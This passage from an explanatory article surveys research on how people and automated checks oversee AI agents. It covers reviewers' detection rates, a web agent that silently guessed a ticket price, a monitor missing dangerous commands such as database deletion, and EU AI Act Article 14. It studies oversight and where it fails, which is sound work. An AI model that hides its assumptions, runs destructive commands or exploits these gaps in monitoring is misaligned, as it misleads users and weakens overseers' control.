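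After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. They seem to have chosen their checks better, and they interpreted the results better. Either the feedback or practice may have caused the improvement. Visible failures also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, though it fits research on automation complacency.

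Clearer displays have so far improved speed more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that searches the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

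The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements, which of them the agent had met, and what it had assumed. In the final study, 12 participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and half of the answers contained errors. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and 77 per cent with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The list of green ticks may have reassured them, even where the agent had ticked a requirement by mistake.

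In the second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They found 39 per cent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks also differed. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem with their automated check, which did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. People and automated checks may both do better if they compare the result with the original request before they read the agent's account of its process.

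### When a machine does the checking

Human review may also get worse the longer people rely on agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people have to pursue their own goals while following a long stream of the agent's actions and judging each one, faster than anyone can do well. They say people start to approve actions by habit, and also become less able to recognise a bad result because they get less practice at the work itself.

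They add that careless approvals could also make the agents worse. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of good work and train models on them, the training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely.

There is fairly strong evidence that people approve agents' work without much scrutiny. The claim that supervising agents weakens people's judgement relies more on self-reports and on studies of other kinds of AI use. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

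Mitchell and colleagues partly support having agents sort, summarise and check work for people. They recommend automating checks that don't need human judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. But they think better tools aren't enough, because explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no display can remove the tiredness of a long session. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and have them practise without AI, and they suggest that reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the agent's.

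The experiments support each side on a different kind of task. The machine did far better than people at the narrow task of spotting a command that would delete a database. When people had to make the much broader judgement of whether an answer was what someone wanted, a helpful display mostly made them more confident.

In Anthropic's experiment, the machine check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those. By a rough estimate, using both would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If people had caught the machine's misses at the same rate as the other dangerous commands, they would have caught about 17. The commands that the machine missed were apparently harder for people too, so a human reviewer is not a fully independent backup.

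But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they could not contribute what a user knows best, his own intentions. Anthropic's engineers studied the machine's failures in the earlier test and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who tells an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history, and he can say so at once.

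People also change what they want as they see results. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Participants who noticed that the price varied by day disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. A second machine can check the arithmetic, but only the family knows which days it would visit.

People and programs can also divide the work of checking in science. Programs can check mathematical proofs written in formal languages such as Lean, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits these programs with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but doesn't need to read every step of the proof.

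Most sciences have no such program. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, so scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect a result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

As AI makes ideas easier to produce, scientists will probably spend more of their time testing and checking them. If a laboratory can test five ideas a month and an agent suggests 100, the scientists must reject or postpone 95, and choosing which five to test takes expert attention.

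### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

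These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that only helps a programmer write ordinary software would usually fall outside both groups.

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A company might therefore provide a stop button and a trained reviewer who, like Anthropic's testers, would refuse only about one dangerous command in seven. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they notice. They would respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training, but warn that employers could use the same records to judge staff performance.
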